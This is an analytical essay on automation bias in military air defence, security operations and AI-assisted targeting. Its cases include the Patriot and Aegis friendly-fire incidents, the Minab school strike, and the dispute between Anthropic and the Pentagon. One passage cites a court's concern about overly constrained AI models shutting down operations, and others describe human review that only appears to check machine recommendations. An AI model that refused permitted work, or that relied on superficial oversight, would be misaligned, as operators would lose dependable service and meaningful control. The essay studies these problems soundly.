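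The aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, which had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor and landed safely. The aircraft took off again the next morning with the fault still there.

Kahn and colleagues contrast Boeing's usual philosophy, in which the pilot can insist on a course of action, with that of Airbus, whose software keeps the aircraft within hard limits. The Airbus approach is vulnerable when those limits disappear. In 2009, ice made the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 disagree, and the autopilot switched off. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* recounts that the software also stopped overriding dangerous inputs, as it normally would have. The junior pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled, and 228 people died. The crew had more than four minutes, but a flurry of alerts made it hard to tell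 what was happening.

### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

Air defence crews may be killed by an incoming missile if they wrongly stop the automated system from firing, but they may also kill people on their own side by trusting the system when it is wrong.

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object on the radar by its flight path and other signs, including whether the object answers a coded radio query. Friendly aircraft answer automatically through a system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). According to MIT Technology Review, the computer's conclusions appear as icons on a screen at the control station, so the crew sees how the computer has classified an object before weighing any evidence.

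*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with Patriot and similar systems. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is an approval mode, and its automatic mode is a veto mode. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is much more likely.

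When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi ballistic missiles because the missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. The Army was very pleased with the result, and by 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance.

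### One minute to identify a Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They queried the object by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

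The computer's rules for recognising such missiles covered the many types worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. They were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could satisfy them. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave its crew no warning. The battery could have queried a second, simpler IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but had never loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where.

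The crew could hardly have provided an independent check. The computer classified the Tornado as a missile partly because there was no IFF reply, and when the crew looked for their own evidence, they checked the same broken IFF device. Skitka's two-person crews had a similar weakness, since both members relied on one aid.

Sources disagree about the battery's mode. Breaking Defense reports that Patriots were in automatic mode at the time. The Ministry of Defence's account, in which the crew decided to launch the missile, fits semi-automatic mode better. Kahn and colleagues mention that a person confirmed the engagement in that mode in some of the 2003 incidents. The British inquiry calls the battery "autonomous", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, the Army had the safeguard that people usually ask for, human approval, and a trained person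 still approved a mistaken launch.

She would not have broken any rule by doing so. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The British board found the rules themselves at fault. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting was the easiest check available, but if the target had been a real missile, the delay could have killed the crew.

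### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any shot, so they improvised an approval mode. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

It failed within two weeks. Interference between radars made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning the batteries should prepare. But the software was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar, but found and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

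The tactical director either didn't know what his order would do or forgot under pressure. He had the authority to withhold approval, but one action now meant both "prepare" and "fire", and he approved firing by accident. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts the crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

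The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. A ballistic missile often arrives before controllers can give that approval. In the loss formulas, *r* fell close to zero, and the Patriots were effectively out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

### Eleven firings and 41,000 flights

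Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units during the invasion, of which nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft. Another account gives three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. That count appears to include an incident in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him and he mistook it for an enemy one. That incident was an error by the pilot rather than a Patriot engagement.

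The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compares the Patriot system's errors with the number of chances it had to make them. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot fire units, which produced millions of radar observations in which a friend could be mistaken for an enemy. If the number was two million, the system fired wrongly once in a million observations. That error rate is very low, but the two errors were a large share of the 11 engagements because there were so few enemy missiles. Had Iraq fired 200 missiles and the crews engaged them all, the same two errors would have been about 1 per cent of engagements.

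Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. It probably hit every one, and none caused damage. The Board still concluded that a largely automatic protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor fit for conditions with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

### What the crews had learned

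The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but had been taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports a briefing in which Army officers acknowledged that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let other skills atrophy, including some that operators need to keep track of everything in the air.

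Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the Army's own board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and thought the system too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the key posts. The most damaging problem was that training never covered what a series of tests had shown, that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected. Operators with the authority to reject the computer's classifications therefore had no reason to think they would ever be wrong.

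Drills are useful when there is only a minute to act, as Bainbridge argued for other emergencies, but these crews had practised only one response. A crew whose drills simulate only real attacks becomes faster at approving, and *r* rises while *c*, the share of needless actions the crew stops, stays low.

The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and teaches operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training was still not much longer and that operators moved on before they became proficient. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also doubts whether any amount of training would be enough, because people are very poor at watching for long periods and then stepping in.

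Hawley accepts automatic firing against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people approving each shot. But he objects that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence it.

### The Vincennes had better data than its crew believed

Fifteen years before the Patriot incidents, the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes made the opposite mistake. Their ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and can direct missiles at them. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, the crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

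In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes that four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire. The official investigation found that Aegis had shown the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues point to the stress of the fight, warnings of an attack that weekend, and the memory of an Iraqi jet that had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

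Such an expectation could make people misread a screen, and the Navy's explanation was that the crew had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they feared. But Ding describes two ways the system made the mistake easier. Its display showed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive figures in their heads or on paper. The system may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting anyone. When the crew asked about the old number, it belonged to a US Navy aircraft that, unlike the airliner, was descending, to land on a carrier far away.

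If the second account is right, Aegis worked correctly only in the sense that each figure was accurate, because the crew couldn't tell which aircraft a figure described. Some analysts think instead that somebody misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as a falling altitude. On any of these accounts, the crew had four times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and became more confident in a mistaken belief during some of that time.

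Aegis might still have fired in its automatic mode, which engages whatever meets conditions that people have set beforehand. A crew expecting an attack might have set those conditions broadly.

### Should a crew lean towards the system or towards itself?

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how an organisation can shape automation bias. The two systems have almost the same modes, from manual identification to automatic firing, but the Army relied more on the system and the Navy more on the crew. On a ship with Aegis, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, even in the automatic modes. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment could well be faulty.

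The same manual also required crews to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and no correct IFF answer came. A sceptical Navy crew in a hurry would reach the same answer as the trusting Patriot crew, because doubting the machine helps only if there is other evidence and time to look at it.

The comparison by Kahn and colleagues can't show which approach is safer, because it covers a handful of incidents from different wars, and the two services faced different threats.

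Within weeks of their paper, on 22 December 2024, another Navy crew shot down one of its own side's F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The crew was aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also has Aegis. Both aviators ejected. The ship had been in the area for four days, and Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link between ships and aircraft regularly went down and that the strike group had left IFF faults essentially unaddressed for weeks. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat centre and didn't know that the IFF was malfunctioning.

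Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found the commanding officer's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. That finding places the blame on his judgement, but the new shift did not know about the fault, much like the Patriot crews, who had never learned that their system misclassified aircraft. In both services, somebody knew which part of the evidence was unreliable, but nobody had told the people who had a minute to use it.

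### Was the fault in the procurement?

Ding argues that investigators begin their accounts too late. He says most US military software followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its operators are first consulted during testing, when changes are expensive. As a result, displays are awkward, developers don't know how crews will use the system, and known faults remain because it is too late to redesign anything.

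He finds all three in these cases. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, argued fiercely but unsuccessfully for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy gave its comments on the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected this before the war.

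His clearest example is a missed action in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Being more alert would not have helped the operators, because they couldn't see the error growing.

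Ding contrasts his explanation with two older ones. According to the theory of *normal accidents*, complex systems with little slack will sometimes fail in ways nobody could foresee. According to research on *high-reliability organisations*, experienced staff and a strong safety culture can prevent most failures. Ding grants that the first explanation fits the false missile that led to the F/A-18 shootdown fairly well. He disputes the second, arguing that even a more experienced Patriot crew would have had too little time and information to overrule a wrong classification.

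The evidence that procurement explains *more* is thinner. Ding himself says the waterfall process was the usual one, so it presumably also produced systems that never shot down friendly aircraft. His one contrasting case is software that the Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and repaired an outage within 12 hours, but scheduling flights leaves much more room for error than identifying a missile. Ding also quotes Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares tracing the Patriot errors to decisions made years earlier, but they hold trainers and unit commanders responsible as well as software engineers.

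Any one of narrower classification rules, a working IFF, the second set of codes or a crew that waited would probably have saved the Tornado. The first three would have used none of the crew's minute, which is more useful to know than which of the four was the real cause. That is a good practical reason to side with Ding and look first at what engineers and planners can fix beforehand, even if he overstates how much procurement explains.

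### What the accident files leave out

The trained crew made the mistake on the Vincennes, failed to catch the system's mistake when a Patriot battery fired on the Tornado, and saved the Lion Air flight that landed safely. Accident files, like crash records, leave out most of the rescues, because no board of inquiry meets when a Patriot operator rightly holds fire. Near misses were reported anecdotally from the 1991 war, and Hawley attributes them to classification errors in automatic mode, but he gives no count. Without knowing how many wrong engagements crews have stopped, nobody can calculate *c* for a Patriot crew.

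Investigations also introduce bias. Ding notes that serving operators usually staff them and may not want to implicate senior procurement officials. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis. Counts of causes based on such reports include many human errors partly because investigators looked for them.

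Aviation has better data where instruments record every event. The Boston radar recordings included pilots who ignored TCAS and came to no harm, and the Air Force can examine each automatic pull-up. Test exercises are the nearest equivalent in air defence, but they can make a crew look more capable than it is. Government auditors found that crews in Aegis trials could roughly predict the location, timing and type of the next threat. In later tests of Patriot software, Hawley still saw errors like those of 2003, especially when operators faced unscripted situations they had not trained for.

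## What happens when analysts review machine recommendations at speed?

Analysts who review a machine's recommendations face steadier pressure than a Patriot operator, who may wait months for the one minute in which her decision matters. New recommendations keep arriving, and each gets only a small share of the analysts' time. Security analysts decide whether to cut a computer off from a network, while intelligence analysts decide whether a building or a person is a military target. An intelligence analyst's mistake can kill people, whereas a security analyst's mistake usually costs the firm money and can often be undone.

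### From alert to containment

Large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches the network for signs of attack. Software raises an alert when activity matches one of a set of rules. An analyst then does *triage*, working out whether the alert was caused by harmless activity, a failed attack or a real intrusion. If there is a real intrusion, she moves to *containment*, for example by disconnecting the computer or disabling the user's account, before repairs begin.

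In approval mode, an analyst has to triage the alert before the tool isolates the computer. Other tools isolate the computer at once, but the analyst still has to triage the alert afterward.

In a user study reported in *SherAgent* (2026), analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one serious alert. *SherAgent* also examined 596 alerts from a working centre. Most of the attacks ended within four hours, but a few lasted up to a month. More than half of the alerts were of a new kind, so analysts had no earlier case to guide them.

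An intruder does damage well before the four hours allowed for a 20-minute review are up. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to get from the first computer they enter to a second one. Its 2025 report gave an average of 48 minutes and a fastest time of 51 seconds. CrowdStrike sells protection against fast intruders, so it has an interest in reporting short times. If the numbers are roughly right, an analyst who starts at once can usually finish before the intruder spreads. If she must first clear three other alerts that take 15 minutes each, she will usually be too late. Only a tool that acts without human review could help against the fastest intruder.

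Defenders also have less time to repair flaws in their software. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projection of one minute by 2028 is an extrapolation and deserves little weight. The tracker measures the time to the first attack anywhere, so most firms have longer. But a firm that approves repairs at a weekly meeting may now be open to attack for days.

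### Most alerts call for no action

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a count by Yang and colleagues of alerts at one real security operations centre, which received 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Only 0.01 per cent, or 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 27 per cent were attempts that compromised nothing, and 49 per cent were correct matches on activity that had a business reason. If an analyst spent ten minutes on every alert, even the quietest day would take 500 people an eight-hour shift.

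Other sources give much lower rates of false alarms. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites surveys that put the rate between 20 and 32 per cent. Much of the gap may come from how sources define a false alarm. If an administrator runs a program that attackers also use, the detection rule has matched correctly, so some people wouldn't call the alert false. Someone deciding whether to disconnect the administrator's computer should count it as false, because disconnecting it would be needless.

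A tool that isolated a computer at every alert would do a great deal of harm. Isolating at every alert is better than never isolating only if one missed attack does more harm than all the needless isolations made for each attack caught.

| Share of alerts that are real attacks | Needless isolations for each real attack |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |

Whether a tool should act immediately depends partly on how much sorting comes first. Software can group related alerts and discard the obviously harmless ones until perhaps one in ten of those left is real. Immediate isolation then makes sense if a missed attack is more than nine times as harmful as a needless block, which is easy to believe for ransomware.

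Teams also reduce alerts by narrowing the rules that produce them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* points out that, unlike triage, which deals with alerts a rule has already produced, narrowing changes the rule permanently. A team might tell its tool to ignore mass file changes in the accounts department between two and three in the morning, when the backup runs. This would save the analysts a false alarm every night, but it would also hide ransomware that started there during that hour. Neither approval mode nor veto mode would help, because the tool would not send the analysts a proposal to review.

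### Do analysts improve on the machine's verdict?

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes an experiment in which 167 security analysts each classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order. Another 59 saw them in an order based on an AI agent's priorities, without being told about the agent. The remaining 56 saw the same order together with the agent's verdicts. This design separates the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, since an agent that only moves the worst emails to the top could make analysts faster without affecting their judgement.

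The experimenters told the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts that it was right about 80 per cent of the time when it labelled an email malicious and 95 per cent when it labelled one harmless. In normal use, the product closes the emails it labels harmless, and analysts review only the rest. Suppose staff report 1,000 emails and the agent labels 200 malicious and 800 harmless. At those rates, 40 of the 200 are really harmless, and a careful analyst can correct those errors. But 40 of the 800 are really malicious, and the product closes them without review, so one in five malicious emails gets through however good the analyst is.

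The tool is therefore semi-automated when it raises an alarm and fully automated otherwise. This may still make sense for an overworked team. The experiment measured efficiency mainly by the number of malicious emails that analysts correctly identified per minute, a rate that can rise even while more malicious emails get through.

Explanations might help analysts judge the machine's verdicts. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI system's advice on alerts and counted how often participants changed their first judgement after reading the explanation. That count is hard to interpret without knowing whether the participant or the AI was right. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a Stanford analysis in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under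 certain conditions, especially when following the explanation was easier than doing the task unaided.

Spatola also reports from his own research on AI assistance in general that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and became worse at noticing even obvious errors when such a system later gave wrong guidance. That matters for teams that give a tool more freedom as they get used to it. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulation in which analysts came to trust an AI assistant that had proved accurate, and began intervening only when necessary. The assistant's accuracy is a good reason to intervene less, but the analysts' trust is a poor one because it also grows when they fail to notice errors.

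Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a way to measure whether a check is independent of what it checks. He applies it mainly to AI models that write and test software, but it works for an analyst and a tool as well:

errors that get past both = tool's error rate × analyst's miss rate + covariance.

The covariance between the tool's errors and the analyst's is positive when both tend to get the same cases wrong. Suppose the tool is wrong about 10 per cent of alerts, and the analyst misses 20 per cent of errors planted at random. If her mistakes were unrelated to the tool's, both would get 2 per cent of alerts wrong. If she instead misses 60 per cent of the tool's own errors, that figure rises to 6 per cent, three times as many. Ghanem calls this multiple the *coincident-failure ratio*, and a ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently. He notes that a person who reads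 the tool's recommendation before forming a view is no longer independent of it. A firm could measure the ratio with planted alerts, and would learn more from it than from a record that an analyst approved every block.

### What does a needless block cost?

The cost of isolating a computer needlessly depends on which computer it is and how long it stays disconnected. In an invented example, a firm loses £40 an hour when a clerk can't work and £20,000 an hour when the payroll server is down on pay day. If an analyst reviews each isolation and reconnects the computer half an hour later when the alert was false, a needless isolation costs £20 for the clerk's computer and £10,000 for the server. If ransomware would do £100,000 of damage and isolation prevents all of it, automatic isolation is worthwhile for the clerk's computer when at least one alert in about 5,000 is real, and for the server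 when at least one in 11 is.

These thresholds are low because the analyst can undo the isolation. She spends the same 15 minutes on the alert as she would in approval mode, but the computer is already offline, so the ransomware can't spread from it while she works. Wiping the disk would stop the attack just as well, but it would destroy files and evidence if the tool were wrong, so there is little reason to let a tool wipe a disk without approval when isolation is enough.

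Some actions that are reversible in theory are slow to undo in practice. In July 2024, CrowdStrike automatically distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it in little more than an hour, but staff took days to repair many of the computers by hand. In the payroll example, the savings also disappear if an analyst takes eight hours instead of half an hour to review the clerk's alert, because the needless block then costs £320.

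An attacker can also provoke a block on purpose. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a colleague's username can lock her out by typing nonsense. Similarly, an intruder who knew what triggers the firm's tool could make harmless file changes on the payroll server that resemble ransomware, and the tool would take the server offline. Approval mode prevents this if the analyst recognizes the trick, but an intruder can set off 60 decoy alerts, which take 15 hours to review at 15 minutes each, and hide the real attack among them.

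Ghanem suggests five criteria for how much autonomy to give a tool: how serious the consequences are, whether people can reverse the action, how urgent it is, whether they can verify the result, and how exposed the tool is to an adversary. He cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems had to work without human help. The systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced acceptable repairs for 68 per cent of those they found. That is a good record, but people can test a software repair before they install it. Most of the five criteria also support letting a tool isolate a laptop. They support it less for a missile strike, which has serious, irreversible consequences and where the enemy may be trying to mislead whoever chooses the target.

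### Twenty seconds per person in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources also said a check of several hundred cases had found the system wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that the role of people in identifying militants "was pushed aside".

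The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that military directives required analysts to examine every target independently. The accounts conflict about what the system did, but less about the review, since officers can have orders to examine every target independently and still spend 20 seconds on each. The 20-second and 10 per cent figures remain allegations by anonymous insiders. The army's records could show how long officers spent on each case.

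At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people on the list would not be militants. Checking that a target is male would catch some errors, such as when a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but it would not catch a man whom the system had mistaken for somebody else. In the loss formulas, *r* would be close to 1 and *c* close to 0.

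### More than 1,000 targets in a day

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House panel in May that AI-enabled systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 operations against Iran. IANS's *AI arms race drives Pentagon overhaul* quotes him as saying, "What once took days now takes seconds."

That is an average of 342 targets a day, or about one every four minutes. On the first day, 28 February, US forces hit more than 1,000, or one every 86 seconds. These figures do not show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people worked at once and some targets had been on file for years.

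One of the sites hit that day was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts of the dead range up to at least 168. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

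Most of the remaining information comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. They told the newspaper that an order for an overwhelming attack had cut the time for finalising targets. Staff used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data, to prepare target lists in minutes instead of hours. The school, still on file as a military site, was among the recommended targets for the first day. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

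The officials also said some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. If so, they made an omission error by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the site had passed a check. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and that the feature has already found some anomalies.

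Staff cuts had removed another check. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon teams that mapped where civilians lived and worked near a target. Central Command, which ran the operation, had gone from ten of these specialists to one. No specialist reviewed the school, and the officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nobody has established that an AI system picked the school by its own analysis, and quotes Central Command's position that people kept the final say over what to attack. The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but a person's approval at the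 end would not have corrected an old database error, which could have led to the same strike without any AI. According to the officials, the software changed how quickly the error passed through the stages at which somebody might have checked it.

Evidence from a longer period is limited. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. He found that civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, and he found no evidence that the AI reduced it. The increase could have other causes, so it doesn't show that AI made the strikes worse, but the findings don't support the claim that faster analysis protects civilians.

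### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

As the campaign against Iran was starting, the US government was in a dispute with Anthropic, the AI supplier that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use the models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, the day before the Minab strike, Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

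After Anthropic sued, a federal judge in California struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She called the Pentagon's decision "illegal and baseless", according to the Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Anthropic asked that court on 13 October to rehear the case (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

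Anthropic and the government worried about opposite errors. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and worried that it would act when it shouldn't, while the government feared that it would fail to act when needed. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The two sides also disagreed about who should decide, since the Pentagon rejects any limit on military action set by a private company.

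Neither Anthropic's position nor the Pentagon's settled how carefully a person must review an AI-assisted target. Anthropic's restriction applied to weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds is involved, so the restriction would allow that kind of review. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the military kept using Claude to support the bombing of Iran during the dispute. Unnamed sources in Kurir's *AI kompanija rekla „ne“ Pentagonu* also allege that analysts used Claude through Maven for tasks that included identifying possible targets.

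### Is a hurried review worse than none?

Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports testimony on this question from a 16 September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that people who supervise several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and stop it in time. She also said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International said such speed makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anybody exercised real judgement before a strike.

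Some critics conclude that a hurried review can do more harm than openly automated action, because it only looks like judgement. One reason is that it can hide how bad the tool is. Suppose a tool picks the wrong person in 10 per cent of cases, and an army would never use it without review. The army adds reviewers, assumes that they will catch nine errors in ten, and accepts the tool because it expects an error rate of only 1 per cent. If the reviewers have 20 seconds per case and catch one error in ten, the real rate is 9 per cent, and the army is using a tool it would have rejected without them.

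A hurried review can also put the blame on the wrong person. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The reviewer absorbs the blame when the whole system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, while the people who set the reviewer's quota and chose the tool may escape blame. The column concludes that the illusion of control can be more dangerous than clearly having none.

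Checking a machine's recommendation can be far quicker than producing it. Software may need to search thousands of sites to suggest one, while an analyst with a recent photograph could notice a playground in seconds. The Cipher Brief's opinion article therefore oversimplifies when it argues that reviewers defeat much of the purpose of using the machine if they redo its work, and much of the purpose of having a person there if they don't. But the analyst does need the right photograph and a reason to look at it. At Minab, the play markings had been visible from above for years.

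An army without reviewers might not be more honest about its tool's errors, though the argument against hurried review also assumes it would be. If an army doesn't measure errors while people review the tool's recommendations, it has no obvious reason to start after removing the reviewers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked at the hearing how far, if at all, the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

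### A person who can refuse

Defenders of human review reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. The law of war requires somebody to weigh the expected military gain against the harm to civilians, and a court can't put a program on trial for getting that wrong. Ghanem argues similarly that, with security software, other tools can do much of the checking, but people must still decide what the system should do, answer for the result, and be able to halt it. A person can also refuse an order because it is morally wrong, even if every fact in the file is correct, while a targeting program will carry it out unless its designers have built in a rule against it.

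The hearing opened with the example of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk who saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were a bridegroom's brothers, celebrating his wedding. A rule that matched gunfire with hostile intent would have marked them as a threat. This one case doesn't show how often soldiers mistake innocent people for threats, and those mistakes are less likely to be used to open a hearing. It does show that refusing to fire requires an independent view of the situation, time to act on it and the authority to stop others, all of which Ellison had.

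An officer who has 20 seconds to review a name on a screen has the authority to decide but hardly any of the other things a proper review requires. The reply therefore strongly supports review that leaves room for refusal, but does little to defend the review that Abraham's sources describe. If a proper review is impossible, someone who cares about moral responsibility would forbid the strike, while someone who cares only about error rates might let a sufficiently accurate machine carry it out.

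### Whose deadline is it?

In missile defence, as with ransomware, the attacker determines how long defenders have to respond. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators in May that a planned space-based interceptor might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch, before it releases decoys (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

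Most of the haste in targeting comes instead from the attacker's own schedule. A naval headquarters does not move, and the side that starts a war chooses the day. If the 2019 note was the first usable sign that the Minab site had changed, staff had more than six years to correct the file. They had only minutes at the end because commanders wanted more than 1,000 targets ready for the first day.

A slower review would also have been feasible. Giving each of 1,000 targets half an hour with a specialist in civilian harm would have taken 500 hours. The ten specialists Central Command once had could have done this in just over six working days, while the one who remained would have needed 12 weeks. For the 37,000 names in Gaza, 100 officers could have spent an hour on each and finished in about nine weeks. These figures are rough, and a good review might take much longer, but an army that can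 plan thousands of strikes can also decide how many people to assign to checking them.

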